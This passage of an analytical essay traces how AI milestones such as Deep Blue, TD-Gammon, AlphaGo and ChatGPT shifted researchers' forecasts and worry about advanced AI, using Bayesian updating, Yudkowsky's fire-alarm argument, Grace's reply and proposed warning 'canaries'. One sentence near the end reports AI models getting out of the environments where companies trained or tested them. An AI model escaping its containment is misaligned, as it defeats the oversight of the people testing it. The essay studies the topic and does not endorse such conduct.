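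It also isn't clear that a win is less worrying because it came from more hardware. If a company can buy a jump from amateur to professional strength, other abilities might appear just as abruptly once someone decides to pay for them. Brundage noted that if DeepMind had tried the same algorithms ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken the algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one step.

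AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked what Grace and colleagues' respondents had predicted for 32 tasks. He estimated that they expected about nine to be feasible by early 2023, and judged that ten were. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities, was 0.19. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The result is decent but not remarkable, since someone who knew that ten of the 32 would happen, but not which ten, could have scored 0.21 by giving every task a 31% chance.

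Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the surveyed researchers expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at playing games. The researchers had answered the survey within a few months of AlphaGo's win, so perhaps the win made them too optimistic about games in particular.

### What should a win teach?

How surprising a win is turns out to be a poor guide to how much it should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule gives a better one. In its odds form, it is

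new odds = old odds × (chance of the win if the belief is true) / (chance of the win if it is false).

Suppose that in 2012 a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) of human-level AI by 2040. She thinks a program has a 60% chance of beating a top Go player by 2016 if human-level AI is coming by 2040, and a 30% chance if it is coming later or never. When one does, her odds double to 2 to 4, so her probability rises from 20% to 33%.

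Now suppose she had given the program only a 5% chance in both cases. The win would astonish her, and she would learn a lot about Go. But the ratio is 1, so the win gives her no evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and she should still say 20%.

The rule also applies when a program doesn't win. With the first set of numbers, a program has a 40% chance of failing to win by 2016 if human-level AI is near and a 70% chance if it isn't. If 2016 ends without a win, her odds fall to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%. Anyone who would shorten their timeline after an early win should lengthen it a little when the win doesn't come.

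In his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that Deep Blue's win mainly taught people that chess was easier than they had thought, because its techniques were hard to apply elsewhere. AlphaGo's techniques seemed more general to him, so he concluded that existing methods would go further than he had expected. In terms of Bayes' rule, he put the likelihood ratio close to 1 for Deep Blue and well above 1 for AlphaGo.

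He also described a selection effect that should make people cautious about any famous first. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is or how easily a shortcut can be found, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. This supports part of the deflationary reading, although it doesn't show that every win is a trick.

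The probabilities in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so researchers who saw the same match could reasonably choose different ratios. LeCun thought the hardest part of AI was still missing, so he had little reason to think a win at Go was more likely if human-level AI was near. Krakovna thought the win showed that fewer breakthroughs remained, so her ratio was higher.

### A shorter timeline with the same danger

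Someone can change their timeline a lot without changing how dangerous they think advanced AI is. Suppose the same researcher gives human-level AI a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, whenever it arrives. A Go program is about equally likely to win whether or not later machines are controllable, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and her estimate should stay at about 5%.

But she should feel more urgency. Before the win, her chance of a catastrophe from human-level AI that arrives by 2040 was 20% × 5% = 1%. Afterwards it is 33% × 5%, or about 1.7%. A survey that asks only about AI's long-run effects would miss this change, because her answer would still be 5%.

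The two estimates are harder to separate if safety depends on having time to prepare. She might think that an earlier arrival leaves too little time for research on controlling such machines, and raise her 5% estimate to 7%. The chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2040 would then be about 2.3%. But to justify that increase, she must already believe that control is difficult and that researchers aren't ready for it, and a Go match provides no evidence for either belief.

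### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

A win might also persuade researchers without making them willing to say so. Yudkowsky began his essay with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

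Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm while checking how others react, and everyone sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going.

He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, will never have such an alarm. People will be able to dispute any sign that it is close, just as they can dispute what smoke under a door means. After every win, someone can argue that the task was easier than people thought, and such arguments have often been right. We can't tell whether a win at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, because we have only one history to look at.

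Experts are also bad at recognising that a technology is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people make such predictions mostly because they feel they don't know how to do something, and that feeling is much the same whether success is fifty years away or two. AI researchers also judge how hard a problem is by their current tools, even though a student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

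He once tested this at a conference, where most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

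The historical examples are less convincing than the story about the panel, because he picked technologies that arrived soon after someone had called them distant. Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake about chess. But his argument depends only on researchers being unable to tell whether AGI is near, in which case waiting for a clear sign is a bad plan. He borrowed Russell's example that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now.

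### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who led several of the surveys of AI researchers, agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to act on risks, but she did not think people were waiting for an alarm or needed one.

She pointed out that fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks that when alarms do work, they often work for other reasons. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, or come with someone in authority who will be angry if people stay. They also give a nervous person a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement.

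In her account, concern usually grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She gives genetic engineering as an example. A few scientists began to worry about certain experiments, and concern spread until biologists held a conference at Asilomar, although other scientists opposed them throughout.

Grace also questioned how much the 1968 experiment shows. A group that stays put may be more biased than a lone person who leaves, or it may be sensibly combining several people's doubts. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They may have been hiding their embarrassment, even from themselves, but their answers don't prove that.

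Her most useful point about the milestones is that an AI result can't make concern respectable by itself, because it worries some researchers and not others. When someone like Stephen Hawking calls AI a problem, he takes responsibility for the judgement, and others can cite him without seeming eccentric. She therefore thought his warning was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. The *New York Times* coverage fits this, since its articles about losing control of AI drew on warnings from prominent people.

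Grace's account also fits the surveys better than the idea that people do nothing until an alarm sounds. Support for more safety research rose by roughly 20 percentage points over the six years from 2016 to 2022, and no single event clearly explains the rise. But Grace admitted that this gradual process might be too slow for AI.

### Agreeing on warning signs beforehand

People can also create alarms deliberately. Grace suggested choosing measurable milestones before anyone has a stake in explaining them away, and getting respected authorities to agree on what precautions should follow.

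Nothing like this existed for Go. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had privately listed a win at Go among the things that would happen shortly before AGI, and became far more worried when AlphaGo won. Another had heard only that a win was ten or more years away. If researchers and funders had agreed in 2012 to treat a win before 2017 as a sign that progress was faster than the trend, and to spend more on safety research in response, AlphaGo would have met the condition. It would still have been a poor alarm if most of them thought Go had little to do with AGI. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an introductory article, people have proposed chess, Go, art and driving as signs that AGI was near, but there was never wide agreement on any of them.

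Etzioni, whose 2016 poll had found few AAAI fellows expecting superintelligence soon, later proposed warning signs that he called canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) lists three: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and conversation systems that can answer complex questions. Chatbots now routinely answer complex questions, but researchers still disagree about how near AGI is.

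Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose. Experts list what current methods can't do and treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone. They then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. A milestone is a canary if it has many outgoing arrows, because reaching it could unlock many others, or if it is a bottleneck on the way to an important one. The method partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about shortcuts, because it favours abilities that support many others over a single impressive feat.

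To illustrate it, they themselves drew a map towards high-level machine intelligence, using Cremer's interviews with 25 experts from fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. They identified three canaries from the map.

- A machine can break what it perceives into separate, reusable concepts. They thought this might support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory.
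- A machine has flexible memory, so it can keep learning and revise old interpretations when it gets new information.
- A machine can reason about things it can't see, such as a person's intentions.

Language models have since become very good at grammar and mathematics, which the map placed after the first canary, the ability to form separate concepts. Yet nobody announced when machines had gained that ability, and researchers still disagree about whether and how they form such concepts. An ability that many others depend on is a good canary in theory, but it is less useful than a win at Go if nobody can tell when a machine has acquired it.

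Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged other weaknesses. Experts may draw the arrows wrongly, especially for a goal as vague as high-level machine intelligence. One breakthrough might lead to the next so quickly that a warning leaves no time to prepare. They still thought a rough map was better than none and preferred some false alarms to missing an important change. They also warned that the method could speed up AI development, because a list of the abilities that would unlock the most progress is just as useful to people trying to build them.

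## Why did Deep Blue cause less alarm than AlphaGo?

Nobody had agreed beforehand on what a machine's win at chess or Go would mean, so different groups drew different conclusions afterwards. AlphaGo clearly worried governments more than Deep Blue had. It is much less clear that AlphaGo worried AI researchers more, or that newspaper columnists were calmer about Deep Blue in 1997.

### Was there more alarm in 2016?

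Among researchers, there is only a fairly small difference to explain. After AlphaGo, a few people who were already worried, such as Krakovna and Yudkowsky, expected faster progress, and we know of no comparable reaction from a researcher in 1997. Nobody surveyed researchers about danger around that time, so we can't compare the wider field.

Commentators may have been at least as frightened in 1997. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) puts Krauthammer's 1997 column, which warned of "the terrors to come", next to Cade Metz's 2016 *Wired* article, "The AI Behind AlphaGo Can Teach Us About Being Human". Of the two, only Krauthammer was frightened, though two writers prove little. Fast and Horvitz quote a *New York Times* article from the time of the rematch, which said pundits were calling the match another milestone in AI's "inexorable advance".

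The difference between the reactions to Deep Blue and AlphaGo is clearest among governments. South Korea's government acted within days of AlphaGo's win, though mainly because it feared falling behind. No government is known to have responded similarly to Deep Blue.

### Did it matter that AlphaGo learned?

Deep Blue's search seemed of little use outside chess, whereas AlphaGo had learned to play and might learn other things. Researchers such as Rossi and Yudkowsky stressed in 2016 how general AlphaGo's methods seemed. In a later interview with Business Insider, Kasparov described Deep Blue as brute force and not a human-like machine.

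But IBM already had a game-playing program that learned, and it seems to have alarmed nobody. In the early 1990s, IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon to play backgammon, in which two players roll dice to race their checkers around a board. Deep Blue's approach of looking many moves ahead would not have worked for backgammon. The dice can fall in 21 ways and each roll allows about 20 moves, so a program that looks ahead faces about 400 possibilities at every turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. TD-Gammon therefore had to judge positions with very little searching.

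Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains how a neural network learned to do this by playing against itself. The network estimated the result of the game from each position it could reach, and it chose the move that led to the best estimate. After every move, the training program changed the network's weights *w* by

Δw = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∂Yₖ/∂w, summed over all positions k from 1 to t.

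Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, and α is a small number that keeps each change slight. Suppose the network estimates a player's chance of winning at 50%, and then at 60% one move later. The 50% was probably too low, so the change in the weights raises it a little. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If λ is 0.5, the position one move earlier gets half as much correction as the latest one, and the position before that gets a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the last moves to the opening.

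The network began with random weights, so its first games were aimless and could last for thousands of moves. After 200,000 games it played at a strong intermediate level, although Tesauro had told it nothing about good play. He then added features he had designed by hand for an earlier program, and the new versions came close to the best human players. TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and 1 point over 40 games in a later test against a former world champion.

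Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, considered chess computers dumb machines that calculated quickly, but wrote that Tesauro had built "a smart machine which learns from experience". TD-Gammon also changed how experts opened the game. For 30 years nearly all of them had responded to certain rolls by "slotting", which risks a checker to claim a valuable point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move, top players tried it successfully, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments. The program arguably changed expert play more than AlphaGo's 37th move had by the end of the Seoul match.

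Tesauro concluded that this kind of learning "may be much more powerful than previously suspected", which is almost exactly what Russell said about existing techniques after AlphaGo's win. Tesauro suggested uses in robot control and financial trading but did not discuss any dangers. Tech Monitor explained to its computer-trade readers how the program adjusted its values after each game and named the IBM workstation it ran on.

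Researchers may have stayed calm because they doubted that the method would work elsewhere. Tesauro himself expected chess and Go to be harder. In those games, the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, and there are no dice to push a program into positions it would not otherwise explore.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, then tested how much the game had helped TD-Gammon. They dropped Tesauro's learning rule and started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. At each step they made a slightly altered copy, had the two play a few games, and moved the network's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's if the copy won clearly. After 100,000 steps the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed much of its success to backgammon, in which a lucky roll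 can reverse the game until quite late. They also wrote that TD-Gammon "stands alone" as a machine that had taught itself from almost nothing to great sophistication.

By 2016 neural networks with many layers had already succeeded with photographs, speech and Atari games, so researchers had evidence that AlphaGo's way of learning worked on different kinds of problems. A program that learns doesn't seem to change what people expect of AI's future unless they also have some reason to think the learning will transfer to other problems.

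### The checkers program that worried Norbert Wiener

An even older learning program did alarm Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by adjusting how much weight it gave to different features of the board. Wiener (1960) used IBM's checkers machines as an example in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He reported that such a machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

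Wiener argued that machines work much faster than people can understand them, so people may not know that they should switch a machine off until it is too late. He also argued that machines do what we tell them rather than what we want, like the magic in stories about wishes that go wrong. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Russell made much the same argument 55 years later with his example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

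Four months after Wiener's article, Samuel replied in *Science* that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and still called his fears largely unjustified.

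Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's bottle factory causes a disaster without one, by carrying out its owner's instructions. Samuel also accepted that machines can have subsidiary intentions derived from the programmer's, and Wiener worried that programmers might not foresee them.

Learning machines may have changed Wiener's mind. In his note, Samuel quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that computers worked at a much lower level than the brain and were dangerous only because of our own stupidity. Eight years later Wiener was more worried, and he gave learning machines as a reason. He is therefore one of the better candidates for a researcher whom a game-playing program alarmed. But he had been writing about automation's social effects since the 1940s, and his worry about speed applies equally to machines that don't learn. Krauthammer later had a similar worry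 about Deep Blue.

Journalists also wrote about the same fear. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper clipping about Wiener with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long *Fortune* article, begins with humanity's ancient fear that its own devices might destroy it.

The same program alarmed Wiener but not Samuel, who understood it best. So how a program works doesn't by itself determine whether people will find it alarming.

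### Was AlphaGo more of a surprise?

AlphaGo's win surprised many researchers, which gave them more reason to ask what else might come early. People often say the win came ten years ahead of expectations. For example, Minocher (2024) makes this claim in *The technological drama of AI*, citing DeepMind's own paper. Some forecasts were much closer.

This explanation falls short because Deep Blue surprised people too. McDermott wrote in 1997 that the win had shocked the world of chess and "surprised many in computer science as well". It surprised him too, but it didn't make him afraid. Tesauro had earlier called his own program's performance "truly staggering" in the abstract of *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*. The ImageNet result also surprised most computer-vision researchers, but mostly didn't worry them.

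Surprise probably helped AlphaGo get attention. But in all these cases, surprise mostly led researchers to reconsider a game or a technique, and it can't explain why some people in 2016 also thought about the dangers of AI.

### A prepared audience

When Deep Blue won in 1997, a researcher who felt uneasy had almost nowhere to turn. By 2016 there were institutes devoted to the risks of advanced AI, funders for research on them, a bestselling book and an open letter with thousands of signatures. When AlphaGo won that year, people who had spent years thinking about those risks were ready to explain what the win might mean.

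The Future of Life Institute interviewed AI researchers after both of AlphaGo's matches, while journalists in 1997 mostly asked whether Deep Blue could think. Part of the apparent difference in alarm may come from the questions people asked.

In 1997 the public already had a picture of a dangerous machine, but it came from a film. According to Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, advertising for the match between Kasparov and Deep Blue used the red eye of HAL 9000 from *2001*. Fast and Horvitz found that the *New York Times* associated AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, and a researcher of that time could easily dismiss a question about dangerous machines as fiction. That was harder in 2016, when Russell, whose textbook many researchers had studied, was asking the same question.

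AI researchers might have had a critic of that standing much earlier if they had been closer to Wiener. Bory and colleagues quote McCarthy's recollection that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He did so several years before Wiener's article on the checkers program, so he can't have been avoiding that particular warning. But as a result, the best-known scientist to warn about learning machines was outside the field that went on to build them.

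Watson is the main case against this explanation. By 2011 the AAAI panel had met and reported, Kurzweil's book had popularized the singularity, and Yudkowsky had been warning about advanced AI for years, yet Watson had little effect on researchers' concern. The case isn't decisive, because the audience was smaller and less respectable then, but it shows that a few worried people aren't enough to make an AI victory cause alarm.

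South Korea's government reacted more strongly to AlphaGo than anyone else, but not because of institutes that studied AI risk. Its officials were prepared in a different way, since they probably already had a funding programme in hand. People in South Korea and at the institutes both understood AlphaGo's win in terms of the problem they already wanted to solve.

### Did the run of successes matter?

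Deep Blue won at a low point for AI's reputation. Fast and Horvitz found that complaints about AI's lack of progress peaked in the *New York Times* in 1988, as funding and interest collapsed. They also found that the newspaper still gave AI little coverage in the mid-1990s. McDermott thought researchers had learned to live on "a diet of solid but unglamorous results". Deep Blue's spectacular win could easily look like an exception in such a field.

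By contrast, AlphaGo came after several years of successes and growing investment. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* was already describing an "AI spring" around 2012. It reported that 160,000 people had enrolled in a free online AI course and 23,000 had finished it, and that people had begun to see intelligent machines as a practical technology instead of a dream. A success looks more like part of a trend when others have just happened, as with Kingdon's aviation accidents.

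But Watson and ImageNet also came during this revival. Progress continued after AlphaGo, yet Zhang and colleagues found researchers no more pessimistic in 2019.

Success can also reassure people, because a growing field offers researchers jobs, grants and interesting problems. When AI coverage in the *New York Times* rose sharply after 2009, optimistic articles increased along with pessimistic ones. Momentum therefore seems to make people take AI's future more seriously without determining whether they hope for it or fear it.

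### What did IBM and DeepMind want?

IBM built Deep Blue partly to advertise its computers, and retired it after the rematch. DeepMind said that it was trying to build general intelligence and that Go was a step towards that goal, so AlphaGo's victory gave people some evidence that the company might succeed.

However, IBM also made grand promises. Minocher cites Hamilton, who studied the Deep Blue match and argued that companies have to present a game as a means to some other end, or the public may think they are wasting expensive technology on a pastime. IBM therefore advertised possible uses of Deep Blue's technology in developing drugs, identifying DNA and managing nuclear arsenals. DeepMind later promised similar benefits in drug discovery and protein folding. Helping to manage nuclear arsenals sounds more alarming than anything on DeepMind's list, but the researchers who commented on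 the Deep Blue match did not discuss it.

The researchers who expected faster progress after AlphaGo also cited its techniques, not DeepMind's ambitions, as their reason. Governments may have cared more about who owned AlphaGo, because it showed them how far ahead a rich American company was. But that would explain their fear of losing an AI race better than any fear of AI itself.

### Conflict in New York, partnership in Seoul

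If frightening publicity caused alarm, Deep Blue should have caused more alarm than AlphaGo. In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compared how the companies and the media presented the two matches, using newspapers, specialist magazines, biographical books, live broadcasts and the main documentaries. He found that in 1997 IBM and broadcasters presented a struggle between humanity and a machine. They described the machine as obscure, humanlike in its play and strong because of its hardware. In 2016 DeepMind and the media presented a fruitful cooperation between people and a new, software-based kind of AI, which they described as transparent and unlike a human player. Bory thinks stories about beauty and trust, such as those told about AlphaGo, can help people accept intelligent machines in everyday life.

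This is consistent with IBM's habit of playing down its machine, since a company can advertise a fight to attract viewers and then reassure them once it has won. IBM also did not fully control the story. Adweek reported that *Game Over: Kasparov and the Machine*, a later documentary, cast the company as the villain, perhaps unfairly.

Minocher objects that Bory's contrast is too neat. Much of the coverage in 2016 was still about man against machine. AlphaGo also depended heavily on hardware, and it was hardly transparent, because DeepMind didn't let Go players examine the program. Observers thought some of its moves looked human and others didn't. These are good objections to Bory's description of AlphaGo, but they affect his account of DeepMind's message less, since a company can present a program as something it isn't. If Minocher is right about the coverage, the two matches looked more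 alike to the public than Bory suggests, and presentation would not explain why either one caused more alarm.

People also found opposite qualities frightening. Krauthammer was afraid because Deep Blue had played "Humanly", which machines were not supposed to do. Yudkowsky was struck that AlphaGo might be winning in ways human experts could not see. Making a machine seem more or less human would therefore not have been enough to prevent alarm.

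The Chinese reaction is a further reason to doubt that presentation mattered most. Curran and colleagues found that Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. Yet it was China's government that adopted a national AI plan the following year.

### Comparing the four events

| | Deep Blue, 1997 | Watson, 2011 | ImageNet, 2012 | AlphaGo, 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
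| Did it learn its skill? | Mostly not | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Surprise to specialists | Moderate | Modest | Large | Large in January, smaller by March |
| Audience prepared to discuss danger | Almost none | Small | Small | Large |
| Momentum in the field | Low | Rising | Rising | High |
| Owner's aim | To sell computers | To sell software for business and medicine | University research | To build general intelligence |
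| Presentation | A fight against a machine | A televised contest, with a helpful computer | Little publicity | A partnership, though the press often described a fight |
| Researchers' concern about advanced AI afterwards | No increase found | No increase found | More urgency, but from progress in general | Shorter timelines, mainly among people already concerned |

Four events are far too few to separate these causes. If AlphaGo was the only one that made any researchers more concerned, the reason could be that its owner wanted general intelligence, that it had a large prepared audience, or that it both learned its skill and beat a famous champion in public. Each explanation fits all four events perfectly. Even if each of the six possible causes could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁶, or 64, combinations, and we have seen four.

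The causes also affected each other. Neural networks that learned from examples produced much of the momentum, which made it easier for people like Russell to find an audience. Even with funding, an AI safety institute in 1997 would have had trouble persuading researchers that the subject was urgent.

Disagreements about a single event are more informative, because the program, its owner and its publicity are the same. Yudkowsky and LeCun disagreed about the same Go match, as Wiener and Samuel had about the same checkers program. Yudkowsky and Wiener already had an argument for why capable machines might be dangerous, and the program gave them an example. This favours the explanation that AlphaGo had a prepared audience, at least for talk about danger. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LeCun and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the techniques.

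AlphaGo's method is a better explanation for the shorter timelines, because researchers gave it as their reason. But TD-Gammon suggests that the method would have impressed them much less without the other recent successes of neural networks. Surprise can have had only a limited effect, since researchers have often been surprised without becoming afraid. DeepMind's aims might have mattered, but only one of the four events can be used to judge this. Presentation is the weakest explanation, because according to Bory, Deep Blue's 1997 match was presented in a more frightening way than AlphaGo's.

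### "But that's not thinking"

The "AI effect", the habit of explaining away a machine's success, may also have weakened by 2016. In her history of early AI, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics would reply "but that's not thinking". If fewer people did this by 2016, AlphaGo would have been harder to dismiss than Deep Blue.

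Krašovec believes that the habit has become stronger. He argues that people automatically attribute awareness to whatever they interact with. They could enjoy doing this with ELIZA, a simple 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, because they knew it was not really intelligent. The illusion becomes hard to control with a machine that performs very well. People feel that anything intelligent must be aware, but they are sure the machine isn't, so they deny that it is intelligent.

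This account doesn't fit the earlier history very well. McCorduck's critics were discussing programs that were weak by today's standards, and the machine that convinced Hofstadter that chess didn't require thought mostly followed rules its makers had given it. Krašovec himself regards programs that apply preset rules as unintelligent, and he doesn't count this as an example of the habit he criticises. McDermott would probably have objected, since he thought any real intelligence would have to consist of small steps that look just as mechanical.

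Krašovec's examples from after 2016 also come mostly from people who write about technology and society. AI researchers do seem to have become somewhat less dismissive. In 1997 McCarthy compared computer chess to racing fruit flies, while in 2016 Rossi, Selman and Russell all gave AlphaGo's methods some credit. Even LeCun, who thought people were making too much of the win, objected that most of intelligence was still missing, not that Go required none. But these are only a few people, and McDermott and Simon had defended Deep Blue.

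Whether people call a machine intelligent has little to do with whether they fear it. Simon was happy to say that Deep Blue was thinking, and he wasn't alarmed. Wiener did not believe that the machines of 1960 were as intelligent as people. But he wrote that even when machines "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence", they may outperform people at particular tasks, and he thought that could be enough to make them dangerous.

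## Have later milestones and accidents moved researchers more?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about six months two of the three deep learning pioneers were publicly warning that AI might escape human control. Neither had reacted that way to an AI winning a game. Since then, AI has also solved famous mathematical problems, and AI models have got out of the environments where companies were training or testing them. These later events can help test explanations that the four earlier victories were too few to tell apart.

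### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton told *The New Yorker* that he expected no superintelligence before 2070. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and wrote that machines might outdo people in 5 to 20 years, though he said he had little confidence in the estimate.

He explained his reasoning to *MIT Technology Review* that month. The largest language models had up to about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, stored far more facts than any one person knows. Hinton thought this might mean that neural networks have a better way of learning than the brain does. A thousand copies of a network can also train on different documents and then combine the changes to their weights, so that each copy gains what the others learned, whereas people have to pass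 on knowledge slowly by talking. Hinton had also been impressed when PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, explained why jokes were funny.

The point about copies applied equally to AlexNet, which Hinton had helped build ten years earlier. Language models seem to have made him take seriously an advantage that neural networks had always had.

Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, and wrote soon afterwards that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year before. He explained that progress had sped up unexpectedly, and pointed to systems that could pass for a person in conversation. He has since said he was also thinking of his children's and grandson's future. His change of mind is close to ideal evidence for a focusing event, because he had played down the danger on the radio in 2014, changed his position within months of ChatGPT's release,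 and named systems like it as a reason.

Yann LeCun, the third pioneer, saw the same models and was not alarmed. He continued to argue that language models lacked important parts of intelligence, a point he had also made about AlphaGo.

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the March letter eight days after GPT-4 came out. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which made a milestone the threshold for the pause. Russell and Bengio signed it, but Hinton did not. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

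Signatories risked little by signing the second statement, since it didn't commit them to anything. But in 2023 many leading researchers put their names to the possibility that AI might kill everyone, which the open letter of 2015 had not mentioned.

The policy entrepreneurs were mostly the same as before. The Future of Life Institute had organised the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, and its 2023 letter quoted those principles. An audience prepared to discuss danger had therefore existed throughout, and Bengio had been hearing the arguments from his student since at least 2014. A prepared audience seems not to have been enough without an achievement that researchers found hard to dismiss as narrow.

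### Why a chatbot did more than a Go program

Unlike AlphaGo, ChatGPT could write essays and computer code, translate, and answer questions on almost any subject. People could watch one program do many things, so they did not have to guess whether its learning would transfer to other tasks.

Researchers, including sceptics, could also test ChatGPT with their own questions, whereas to judge Deep Blue or AlphaGo they had to rely on a few games that a company had arranged. Specialists had worked with earlier language models since at least 2020, so not all of them were surprised, but the public and many researchers outside the leading laboratories first encountered the technology at the same time.

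Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat ChatGPT's release as a focusing event. They use the term more loosely than Birkland does, including product launches that a company stages to attract attention. They offer three reasons why ChatGPT caused more discussion than DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator: more jobs involve producing text than images, readers find it harder to tell a machine's text from a person's, and Microsoft put the technology into widely used products.

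One study analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million people from the first two months. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to join the discussion early and to be positive, while people whose work centred on writing tended to join later and to be more sceptical. The discussion became more critical over time, mostly because sceptics joined rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. For example, if 70 of the first 100 people to comment are positive and 40 of the next 100 are, the positive share falls from 70% to 55% even though nobody has changed position.

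The same thing could happen among AI researchers, so a longer list of worried signatories doesn't prove that many people became more worried. Hinton and Bengio matter because each changed his own view. The tweets are evidence about the public rather than researchers, and they stop on February 1, 2023, before either man spoke out.

Evidence from Sweden suggests that the two men were not typical. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, the last from October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians 14. The number of pieces about risk rose after ChatGPT's release, but most of the increase concerned short-term risks such as bias and lost jobs. Only 11 of the 74 were mainly about long-term or hypothetical dangers, including threats to humanity's existence.

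No computer scientist wrote any of those 11, although computer science was the most common discipline among the academic authors. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written a February 2023 article whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" (a colleague classified it for the study). The sample is small, with only 74 articles from one country, and opinion pages are a poor guide to what people think privately. But in Sweden, ChatGPT did not lead the people who knew most about the technology to write about catastrophe.

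The international surveys show a similar pattern. Researchers' timelines shortened by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but their median estimate of the danger did not rise. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led a few very prominent researchers to change their views of the danger, while many more changed their views of how fast AI was advancing.

### The mathematical results of 2026

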